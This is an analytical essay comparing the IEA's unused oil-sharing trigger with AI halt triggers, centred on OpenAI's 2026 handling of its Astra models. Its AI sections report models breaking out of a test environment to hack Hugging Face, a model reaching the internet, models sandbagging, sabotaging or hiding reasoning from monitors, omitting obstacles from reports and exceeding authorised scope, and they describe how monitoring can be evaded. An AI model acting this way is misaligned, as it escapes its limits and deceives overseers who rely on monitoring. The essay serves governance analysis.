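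Some economists who preferred to let the market distribute oil still wanted governments to plan ahead. In an earlier article on giving the market a chance in the next oil shock, Horwich and Weimer wrote that an essentially free-market response would probably last only if governments had prepared for it substantially. They argued that once a disruption had begun, only steps a government had already planned could reduce its costs. Resources for the Future's *International Planning for Future Oil Crises* likewise called for more preparation among IEA members at a time when oil was plentiful and prices were falling. These arguments support commitments about stocks more clearly than a duty to give oil to another country.

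A more pessimistic group doubted that governments would comply. Donovan reports that, according to an internal Energy Department document, American officials doubted the plan would work in a real emergency, even as the Reagan administration publicly supported the IEA. Gottlieb, a doctoral student at Columbia University in the early 1990s, argued that members would not share because an agreement on something as vital as oil needs common interests and a dominant power willing to lead. In the Suez crisis of 1956, the United States had enough oil and influence to keep the Western system working despite its quarrel with Britain and France, but by 1973 it no longer had them.

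Gottlieb writes that in 1979 each government feared others would take advantage if it cut its demand, so it bought all the oil it could. The large oil companies could do less than in 1973 to spread the shortage, because their share of the oil trade had fallen from 90 to 50 percent. He also claims that the IEA knew members would never accept the cuts that sharing required. That may be true, but he cites no document or official to support it.

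Gottlieb's comparison of 1979 with 1980 is more persuasive. Like Badger and Belgrave, he credits market conditions more than the agency's advice for the calmer response to the second crisis. He quotes Keohane, who thought the agency's monitoring and calm advice might have done as much as any other measure to avoid a price rise in 1980. Spot prices rose anyway, so Gottlieb's explanation is better, but it doesn't rule out a small contribution from the agency, which is all Keohane claimed in 1982.

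Gottlieb's theory has its own weakness. It requires a leading country to be willing as well as able to lead, but outsiders can usually judge willingness only by whether the country led. In 2026 the United States had far more oil to export than in 1979 and pledged over 40 percent of the stock release, but in October it threatened to withhold diesel from Europe. After the fact, the theory could attribute the pledge to willingness to lead and the threat to a lack of it.

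The readings make different predictions about a country that has lost more than 7 percent of its oil. If Keohane is right, better information should improve cooperation even if nobody applies the treaty's formula. The economic case against allocation implies that even willing governments with perfect data would leave the system unused as long as the country could buy oil. The pessimists would expect other members to refuse help even if the country could not buy oil.

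The decisive case would therefore be a member that is over the threshold and can't buy oil at a price it can afford. Sweden could attract oil by raising its price ceilings, and Japan bought American cargoes in 2026. Turkey came closest in 1980, when it had little money and a closed pipeline, but the pipeline reopened before the country ran out of oil.

### Whether the unused rule deterred anything

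A rule can work even if no one ever applies it. Oil sharing could have deterred exporters from imposing an embargo by making one less damaging, or given members a reason to fix shortages early.

Suppose exporters cut off 0.5 mb/d to a country that normally uses 2 mb/d. Without sharing or other suppliers, it loses 25 percent of its oil. Under the selective trigger, it absorbs 7 percent, or 0.14 mb/d, and the other members provide 0.36 mb/d. If those members normally use 38 mb/d, they give up less than 1 percent of their consumption. The exporters do much less damage to their target and may still lose customers.

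The threat works only if exporters believe it. The Oil & Gas Journal wrote that the programme was effective "only as a bluff" against countries that withheld oil for political purposes. It said the bluff was worth less in 1997 than in the 1970s, because those countries had more to lose from an embargo and the market could replace more of the missing oil. These changes would have made embargoes less likely even if the IEA had never existed, so the absence of another embargo like that of 1973 is weak evidence that the programme deterred exporters.

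Better evidence would be exporters' own records, such as minutes showing that ministers rejected an embargo because IEA members would share oil. Without such records, researchers could examine which countries exporters threatened. If the system deterred embargoes, exporters should have threatened IEA members less often than equally vulnerable countries outside the agency. Threats against members should also have become more common after 1979, when newspapers had reported Sweden's request and no sharing followed. If neither pattern appears, the system probably did not affect exporters' decisions.

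Deterrence can't explain why the trigger went unused in the crises that did happen. The prospect of oil sharing could not have prevented Hurricane Katrina or the Iranian revolution. When Iran attacked shipping in 2026, it was at war and had much more at stake than how oil was distributed among importers. Once such a disruption had begun, members still had to decide whether to share.

There is direct evidence that the trigger encouraged early action at least once. In December 1980 ministers agreed to correct serious imbalances between countries, partly to keep any member from reaching the selective trigger. They may have believed that a country with a supply shortfall above 7 percent would gain a right to their oil. But they may also have wanted to avoid refusing another request so soon after Sweden's, in which case they were worried about embarrassment rather than the treaty's obligations.

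Data on individual countries could show how often this happened. Suppose that without intervention, members' losses in a crisis would be spread evenly between 1 and 10 percent. If governments helped mainly to avoid the trigger, many countries should end up just below 7 percent and very few just above it. Help should also increase sharply as a country approaches that level, and minutes should record the trigger as the reason. If governments were instead responding to prices or to pressure from allies, losses should not cluster just below 7 percent, and help should not jump near it.

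The stock releases of 2005 and 2011 look more like responses of the second kind, because the supply losses were small compared with the general trigger.

### What disuse reveals about preferences

IEA members have released stocks together six times and apparently never started the sharing system. In five of those cases, the members' overall supply loss seems to have been below the 7 percent threshold for sharing, so those releases don't show that governments would have rejected sharing if the treaty had called for it.

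The 2026 release is more informative because the group had probably crossed the threshold, which would have made sharing a real alternative. But there is no public record of a request or a vote, so it is unclear whether governments rejected sharing or the Secretariat never offered it to them. Officials who expect a refusal may not ask, and sharing then goes unused just as it would if governments had refused.

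Sweden's request in 1979 is the clearest case involving a single country, but its shortfall may have been much closer to the trigger than the 17 percent in press reports suggests. Gottlieb, citing Keohane, writes that the agency found that Sweden's supply was down 7.7 percent. At that level, other members would have owed Sweden only 0.7 percent of its normal consumption, or about 3,500 barrels a day. The cost of that oil can hardly explain the refusal. Members may have worried about setting a precedent or causing panic, or doubted that data with errors of several percentage points could show a loss of 7.7 percent.

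Sources disagree about Turkey's case. Gottlieb, following Kapstein, writes that Turkey asked the agency to start sharing in 1980 and that the Governing Board decided against it after long talks, with Turkey down to about five days of reserves. The IEA's history describes consultations that had reached no conclusion when more oil arrived. On that account, members may only have been slow to decide. If Kapstein is right, they refused a country in serious need, which is stronger evidence of their preferences than the marginal Swedish case.

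A refusal to share also doesn't prove that governments prefer discretion, because they may dislike what this rule requires, such as cutting consumption and giving up cargoes, and be willing to follow another. The rules they wrote later are better evidence of what they prefer than how often they used the old one. In 1984 they could have agreed to release a fixed amount of oil automatically after a certain loss of supply, without allocating oil between countries. They chose CERM instead, and in 1995 they extended it to losses of any size.

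The IEA's member governments kept the 1974 treaty, which suggests they saw some value in its promise of help. But the sharing rules placed little burden on them while nobody applied them, and the treaty's reserve requirement was useful even without them. The governments' plan of January 1991 came closest to an automatic stock release, but it covered only a single war.

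## AI halt triggers and how they have fared

AI companies began publishing commitments to stop work on dangerous models in 2023. The hardest test of these commitments so far came in 2026, when OpenAI concluded that one of its models had reached a level at which company policy called for a halt.

### The parts of a trigger

An AI halt trigger has five parts:

- an indicator, such as a model's score on a hacking test or the computing power used to train it
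- a body that judges whether the indicator has reached the threshold
- a required action, such as stopping training or withholding a release
- a default, meaning what happens if nobody decides anything
- a condition for resuming.

Suppose a company promises to stop training any model that can break into a bank's computers by itself. If the promise doesn't specify who runs the test, an engineer and the chief executive could reach opposite conclusions and each claim the right to decide. The halt could also last anywhere from a day to ten years if the promise doesn't specify what the company has to fix before it resumes training.

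The required action must also be defined precisely, because companies train a model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text by processing a huge amount of it. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as writing software and receives rewards for success. A company can stop one stage and continue the other, or stop both and let its staff keep using its existing models.

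### Company policies, laws and proposed treaties

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. The commitments were voluntary, and the companies chose their own thresholds and judged their own models.

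Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

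The argument for this change is reasonable, since a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But the new condition makes a pause least likely when the race is close, which is also when companies have the most reason to cut corners. Anthropic would also have to estimate its rivals' progress, much of which they keep secret.

Existing laws mostly leave the thresholds to the companies. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but they write it themselves and can revise it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a halt trigger. Developers that sign it agree to go ahead with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, though they set the criteria themselves.

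In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document on how its practices meet these requirements (OpenAI, 2026). It described some of its other safety practices as going beyond current law, so it is unclear whether a regulator could enforce its promise to halt.

Treaty proposals would take the decision away from the companies. Supporters of a conditional AI safety treaty, including the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, want governments to agree now to stop the riskiest training if public AI safety institutes find that humans might lose control. The institutes would base their findings on tests of the most advanced systems.

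The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, proposed a simpler indicator in 2025. Its draft agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations from the start, even if no one had found a dangerous capability. Ten thousand chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, would reach that limit in about three days.

Inspectors can estimate computing power from the number of chips and the length of a run, so this limit is harder to dispute than a judgement about loss of control. But developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing, so a fixed limit would protect less over time. No group of governments appears to have adopted either proposal, so the companies' own policies are the only halt triggers with a record to examine.

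### OpenAI's promise to halt

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical. It could continue developing a model only if the model scored high or below with safeguards in place, and could release it only at medium or below. The blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* interprets a critical rating as "do not train further", and ideally as a reason to return to an earlier version of the model or delete it.

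OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps only the two upper levels. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development as well. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can do either of two things without human help:

- find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems
- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

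At that level OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". This clause requires only a written specification, but the framework also requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, so the company has to put them into practice too.

OpenAI judges all of this itself. A Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leadership appoints for one-year terms, reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The group considers all available evidence, so a test score alone doesn't settle the matter. The chief executive or someone he designates then decides, and can do so without the group. A committee of OpenAI's board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

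The framework sets no deadline for judging whether a model is Critical. If the group is slow or undecided, the halt clause doesn't apply yet, although the framework calls for extra safeguards as soon as the company expects a model to reach that level.

OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must rigorously confirm the facts, announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer and find that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. These are real limits, but OpenAI again judges whether it has met them.

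The ailabwatch blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* considered the 2025 version clearly better organised than the first but "underspecified". It mainly objected that OpenAI didn't state how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This omission mattered once OpenAI had a Critical model.

### Astra reaches the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, was Critical in cybersecurity. It had reached this conclusion the night before. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

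Eleven days later, some training and testing of Astra met the new requirements, but a significant number of tasks were still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on 28 August.

OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), making it the company's first model at that level. Strong evidence supported the designation. In one expert-led test, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and used them to run commands on the computer running it. In another, it combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

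In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard version refuses more advanced cybersecurity tasks, including writing code that demonstrates how to exploit a flaw. A small group of testers got access to those capabilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend access to more people working on cyber defence.

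### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

OpenAI's release of Astra is easier to reconcile with its framework than Astra's development is. The framework allows OpenAI to release a Critical model if its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and the company found that they did. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also had filters and monitors in place as a further safeguard against the requests Astra did not refuse.

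OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI also disclosed that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and could sometimes carry out certain kinds of sabotage unnoticed.

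The company replied that it had seen this mainly when it instructed the model to hide, and that Astra broke security rules less often than Sol overall. That is a fair defence of the release, but a model that can hide its abilities makes the indicator less reliable, since a low score may no longer prove that a future model is below the threshold.

The development in August is harder to defend. A strict reader would expect OpenAI to stop all development of a model that might be Critical until it had written the necessary standards. On 7 August, OpenAI was still introducing the stricter controls, and it let work on Astra continue wherever that work already met them. By 18 August, it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements. It had also restarted the large run for future versions of Astra four days before the formal designation.

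OpenAI could give two answers. First, the halt clause applies to a model that *is* Critical, and in August the company had said only that it couldn't rule this out. It had the safeguards by the time it designated the model Critical, so on this reading the duty to halt never took effect. Second, the company needed to run Astra to test those safeguards, and it prioritized safety work when it moved tasks to the more secure environments.

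The first answer is legally neat but makes the promise nearly worthless, because a company could always finish its safeguards before it finished its evaluation. The framework itself calls for "extreme caution" with models that are forecast to reach the Critical level. The second answer is better, but it justifies only testing the model, not training its successors.

OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected "to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". It appears not to have published such an update before it designated Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way. On 28 September the company was still working on a framework for its new practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

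OpenAI therefore slowed development considerably but did not halt it in the ordinary sense. Outsiders can't fully check whether it met its own standard for a Critical model, because it described many of the controls but doesn't appear to have published a complete standard.

### What caused the pauses of 2026

OpenAI had already paused some work in July for a different reason. During a test of hacking skills, its models broke out of a controlled environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Astra was not one of the models involved.

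OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then examined each task separately before allowing it to resume.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it announced the pause on 18 August, it gave both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. But if the two weeks were over by then, the pause had begun by 4 August, before the company concluded that Astra might be Critical. The break-in is therefore the more likely cause, and OpenAI's account of 1 September supports this.

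On 20 September another model in training used a faulty network setting to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's later account, puts the pause at 11 days.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents (models that can take actions on a computer) attack its research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found flaws that let them escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

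The table lists these measures along with a delay at Anthropic and OpenAI's withholding of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In each case, the company made the decision itself.

| Work affected | Main cause | What allowed it to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that could execute code or reach the internet, July | Break-in at Hugging Face | New controls, approved task by task |
| Reinforcement learning on models for release, two weeks | Mainly the break-in | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
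| Astra work below the stricter standard, from 7 August | Possible Critical capability | Moving each task to a secure environment |
| Largest planned reinforcement learning run, until 28 August | The break-in and the evidence about Astra | New safety and security requirements |
| Training and internal use of the most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | A model's access to the internet | Attack tests and repairs |
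| Pre-training of new advanced models at Anthropic | Company's judgement | End of a six-week delay |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Results of internal tests | Still held back on 18 November |

The pause of 7 August is the only one that a threshold set in advance clearly caused, and it covered only part of the work on Astra. The threshold probably also contributed to the delay of the largest run. The broadest pause, in September, followed an incident unrelated to a capability score. Anthropic said its own delay was independent of any safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report based on TechCrunch's coverage.

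OpenAI doesn't appear to have said in advance how it would decide that training could resume. It restarted training in October and announced this about three weeks later, on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had reported weaknesses they found in a trial review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

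### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the model as an example of work the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

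OpenAI based this decision on how the model behaved, whereas the thresholds in its 2025 framework measure what a model can do. The framework lets OpenAI withhold a release if its safeguards are inadequate, but it sets no numerical limit on how often a model may exceed its instructions. OpenAI could have released GPT-6.1 Astra and argued that monitoring would catch the violations. It chose not to, at some commercial cost, so it was more cautious in this case than its written thresholds clearly required.

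Users got a successor instead of GPT-6.1. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for two further models, on 17 November. GPT-6.2 Astra was again Critical in cybersecurity. It performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether a model behaves as intended, but it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work and, in some tests, was better at evading monitoring of its chain of thought.

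In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi credited OpenAI with reporting these results openly but doubted that its precautions would be enough "if it mattered most". He expected chain-of-thought monitoring to lose much of its value soon and saw no plan to prevent this. OpenAI also monitors what models do and has acknowledged that it needs other methods, which partly answers his concern, but it has not shown that those methods can make up for the loss.

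GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released at the High level for AI self-improvement, meaning it helps the company's researchers about as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. The next level, Critical, again requires a halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards. A model reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it speeds up progress so that a new generation takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, "sustainably for several months".

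The second test could come too late. OpenAI gives four weeks per generation as an example of the faster pace. If "several months" means twelve weeks, the company would have developed three more generations before it could confirm that the first had crossed the threshold. The test of superhuman ability could give an earlier warning, but people are much more likely to disagree about whether a model has met it.

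### Automatic stops within the company

OpenAI has made smaller halts more automatic than large ones. Under the monitoring rules it described in August, detectors examine a model's internal activity as it produces text and refer anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

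Under this rule, work is supposed to stop if nobody reaches a conclusion, a default that the Preparedness Framework lacks. People still have to carry out the pause, but OpenAI later built a control room that can cut off a model's further output within 35 seconds of an order. The control room doesn't rely on each research project having its own off switch.

Such stops are easier to accept because each one interrupts a single task, and a false alarm may waste only a few hours. But OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it monitored. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company also warned that safeguards in the released version of Astra might wrongly interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

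By the autumn, OpenAI was extending a similar default to whole training runs. In September it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. It based this on the safety case, which the nuclear and aviation industries use to argue from evidence that a system is safe enough. By 18 November it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and from there to release.

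If OpenAI applies these rules strictly, a team that can't make its case has to wait, even if no one has found that the model crossed a threshold. But OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, and it still reviews the arguments itself. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review a decision, and a board committee provides oversight.

### A proposal for industry-wide thresholds

On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, asked competitors to accept common limits, under which developers would have to prove they have sufficient safeguards before their models pass agreed levels of capability, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They cited the competitive disadvantage caused by the September pause. With common standards, a careful company would not lose ground to its rivals.

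The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued a week earlier that developers should agree on how much monitoring must improve before they cross each threshold. Such a rule might have delayed GPT-6.2 Astra, which was harder to monitor than its predecessor in some tests.

To measure capability, OpenAI suggested combining other evaluations with perplexity, which is a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to each piece of text that actually comes next, its perplexity over N pieces is:

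Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one-quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it one-half has a perplexity of 2. Since lower perplexity means a better model, a threshold would apply once perplexity fell below an agreed figure.

Perplexity is easy to calculate and would give developers early warning, because it can be measured during pre-training. But Pachocki concedes that figures from different companies are hard to compare, partly because companies divide text differently. For example, a model that gives a whole word a probability of one-quarter has a perplexity of 4 on that word. Another company's model that splits the word into two pieces and gives each a probability of one-half has a perplexity of 2, although it predicts the word no better. The companies could avoid this problem by testing their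 models on the same text and calculating the result per character.

He also admits that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, which is a more serious problem. Companies often produce those improvements through reinforcement learning, the stage of training that OpenAI paused in August and September. A model could become much more dangerous at that stage while its perplexity stayed the same, so the other evaluations would have to detect the change.

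OpenAI published perplexity figures for its own models, but they come from its internal code and outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments would have. A few hours before OpenAI published the proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented proposals for legislation on the pace of AI development.

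## What the oil record implies for AI halt triggers

Writers on AI governance have borrowed from many older institutions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists the International Civil Aviation Organization, the CERN physics laboratory, financial standard-setters and arms control agreements among their models. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes that governments jointly suspend risky AI experiments in an emergency, and its model is the World Health Organization's emergency committee. Nobody appears to have published a comparison with the IEA's oil-sharing trigger, so the argument below is new and critics have not yet tested it:

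1. Governments agreed on an emergency trigger and left it unused when its conditions held.
2. They left it unused because of features of the trigger.
3. AI halt triggers share those features.
4. AI halt triggers are therefore likely to go unused when their conditions hold.

### Did governments leave the trigger unused?

There are very few cases to go on. The best candidates are Sweden in 1979, perhaps Turkey in 1980, and the group as a whole in 2026. If we start by treating every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, then after three failures in three cases, the chance that such a trigger works next time is (0 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2), or 20 percent. That makes disuse likely but far from certain. This estimate treats the cases as independent, although governments in 2026 knew what had happened to Sweden.

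In each case, the process stopped at the same point. As far as the public record shows, officials never made a finding, so the votes needed to overturn one never mattered. Anyone designing an AI trigger should therefore worry more about whoever has to declare that a model has crossed the threshold than about the vote to overturn that declaration.

### Was the design to blame?

One objection is that governments didn't want to share oil, and that no wording would have changed this. The objection is partly right. Governments themselves weakened the trigger, with the exclusions of 1980 and the stocks-first policy of 1995, and they would have had little reason to do that if they had wanted to use it.

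But Sweden's case reflects the trigger's design as well as the other members' unwillingness. Helping Sweden would have required very little of them, and the design let them avoid even that small duty without a vote and with almost no political consequences. A better design can make a halt politically harder to avoid, though it can't make people willing to halt.

Some of the people who would have to halt don't want to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise isn't tied to any indicator, and only Anthropic would judge whether the condition had been met.

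### Do AI triggers share the features?

The table compares the oil trigger with the halt triggers that AI companies have written for themselves.

| Feature | Oil-sharing trigger | Companies' AI halt triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Does the indicator track the harm? | Partly. It counts missing oil, but much of the damage came through prices | Partly. Tests measure what a model can do, but not how many people use it or for what |
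| Can outsiders measure it in time? | Only with the oil companies' data | Only with the developer's cooperation |
| Who makes the finding? | International officials | The developer |
| What happens if nobody makes a finding? | No sharing | Work continues |
| Who bears the cost? | Members that have more oil than their entitlement | The developer that halts |
| Is a milder measure available? | Stock release | Restricted access or a short pause |

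The companies' triggers are weaker than the oil trigger in terms of who makes the finding, since the IEA's officials at least didn't work for an oil company. Some of the companies' promises are also too vague to apply. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer's commitment to "pause development when necessary" for not specifying what would make a pause necessary.

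Measuring whether a trigger has been reached is about as hard for AI as it was for oil. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects important new capabilities when the logarithm of a model's perplexity falls to about 0.68-0.7 (quoted and criticised in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Because companies divide text into pieces differently, comparisons between their models could be off by more than the width of that range. If one model scores 0.75, an equally good model that divides the text into 10 percent more pieces scores 0.75 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.68, and appears to have reached the threshold.

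Perplexity may also be a poor guide to harm. In Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki concedes that nobody knows how low perplexity can go. As models approach that minimum, he expects smaller improvements in the score to correspond to larger jumps in ability. A limit that looks cautious today could therefore trigger a halt too late, and developers can't calculate in advance how late.

A voluntary halt won't work because the developer bears the full cost but gets only a small share of the benefit. If a halt costs a developer $2 billion in lost sales and lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point, it is worth $10 billion to the world. But if the developer would bear only 2 percent of the damage, the halt is worth just $0.2 billion to the developer, so it keeps training. An oil importer that gave up cargoes at least gained a claim to help in the next crisis, whereas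 a developer that halts alone gets nothing from its rivals in return.

The best reply is that AI triggers don't have to be like this. Several proposals change one feature or another:

- **The indicator.** *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would block any training run above a fixed amount of computing power, which is easier to measure than a capability.
- **The data.** *The Closing Window* (2026) would gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track chip production, so inspectors would depend less on what developers tell them.
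- **The finder.** Amodei wants a qualified public agency to set capability thresholds, though he proposes no values, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.
- **The default.** A group of more than two dozen researchers wants manufacturers to switch to chips that can run existing models but are no practical use for training new ones. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes the result as a "hardwired" pause of about ten years.

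The chip proposal is the closest of these to an electrical fuse, because nobody would have to make a finding once developers had only such chips. But it has no threshold, so governments would have to accept the full burden now, before anyone had shown that a particular model was dangerous. So far they have refused. Existing AI triggers therefore share the oil trigger's weak features. The proposals share them to a lesser extent, but most of them avoid a weakness by requiring governments to give up more.

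### What a stock release would be for AI

AI developers also have milder options than a halt. They can restrict who uses a model, wait before using it to build the next one, or pause one stage of training. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models, postponed a large training run by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day wait before a new model can help improve its successors. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

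These measures delay AI progress by less than their length suggests. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model to estimate how long each would postpone certain milestones. A 60-90 day wait after every improvement from January 2027 would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait would postpone it by about two weeks. Postponing one training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since the company's other research continues. He thinks that last figure is slightly too low, and all the estimates are very uncertain, but even tripling it would give a delay of little more than a week.

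Whether a milder measure can replace a halt depends on the source of the danger. If criminals might misuse a model that a company sells, the company can refuse to sell the dangerous capability and may not need to stop training. Restricting access protects much less against a model that breaks out of a test or a thief who copies it. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, points out that theft can be very harmful even if the developer never releases the model. For escape and theft, restricting access only postpones the decision about a halt.

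Delay was usually acceptable for oil. If a government releases stocks a month late, the country suffers a month of high prices, but the oil still helps when it arrives. No reserve can make up for a dangerous model that someone has stolen and copied. If continuing to work on such a model carries a 3 percent chance of theft or escape each month, the chance over six months of milder measures is 1 − 0.97⁶, or about 17 percent. The IEA's policy of trying stock releases first was sensible for most oil crises, but trying milder measures first could be a serious mistake for AI.

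An unnecessary halt can also do lasting harm if a less careful rival takes the lead, which is one of Amodei's reasons for opposing a pause. Westover puts the American lead over China at several months. If that is right, the United States could halt briefly without losing its lead, but not for several years unless China stopped too.

The IEA's 1995 policy also let governments stay below the threshold by merely planning a stock release. A developer could likewise stay below a halt threshold by counting safeguards it had not yet finished. The finding that triggers a halt should therefore be based on what a model can do without those safeguards.

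### Would disuse mean that nobody acts?

The oil trigger went unused, but Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks politicians will soon become alarmed by the speed of AI progress and, if nobody has prepared anything better, will shut down a laboratory or two or ban new models. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, likewise argue that a crisis could overcome resistance that now looks immovable. They want governments to draft treaties in advance and give AI safety institutes emergency powers with "pre-defined trigger conditions".

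A crisis can lead countries to make a commitment without giving them the will to carry it out. Oil-importing countries that could agree on little in October 1973 signed the IEA's demanding treaty 13 months later, but then avoided using its central rule for half a century.

Governments and companies will probably do something when a dangerous model appears, as OpenAI did several times in 2026. But they are likely to leave the halt they wrote down beforehand unused, and their response will probably be milder and may come later.

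### A worked example: a trigger for hacking ability

The design below is one way to apply these lessons. It assumes a treaty among 15 governments, including the United States and China, and all its numbers are illustrative. The named capability is taking over well-defended computer networks without human help. Evaluators switch off the model's refusals, give it 50 test networks it has never seen and count how many it takes over completely.

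| Networks taken over | What must happen |
|---|---|
| 5 to 9 | The developer keeps the model on isolated computers and lets only approved security researchers use it |
| 10 to 19 | The developer also stops all training that would make this model or its successors more capable |
| 20 or more | All developers stop training models beyond the level of those they already have |

The other rules are as follows:

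- **Independent finder.** A public institute runs the tests. A levy on all developers pays for it, and its director serves a single six-year term.
- **Fixed deadline.** Tests start automatically whenever a developer finishes a more capable model, and nobody may use the model for anything else in the meantime. The institute has 21 days to publish its result. If it publishes nothing, the measures for 10 to 19 networks begin.
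- **Supermajority to stop a halt.** A halt starts on the day of the finding. It takes 12 of the 15 governments to stop it, they vote in public, and an absence doesn't count as a vote to stop.
- **Restart test.** A second team makes 300 attempts to get the model past its new safeguards and into an outside system. If every attempt fails, training can resume. After 180 days, 8 votes are enough to end the halt without a test.

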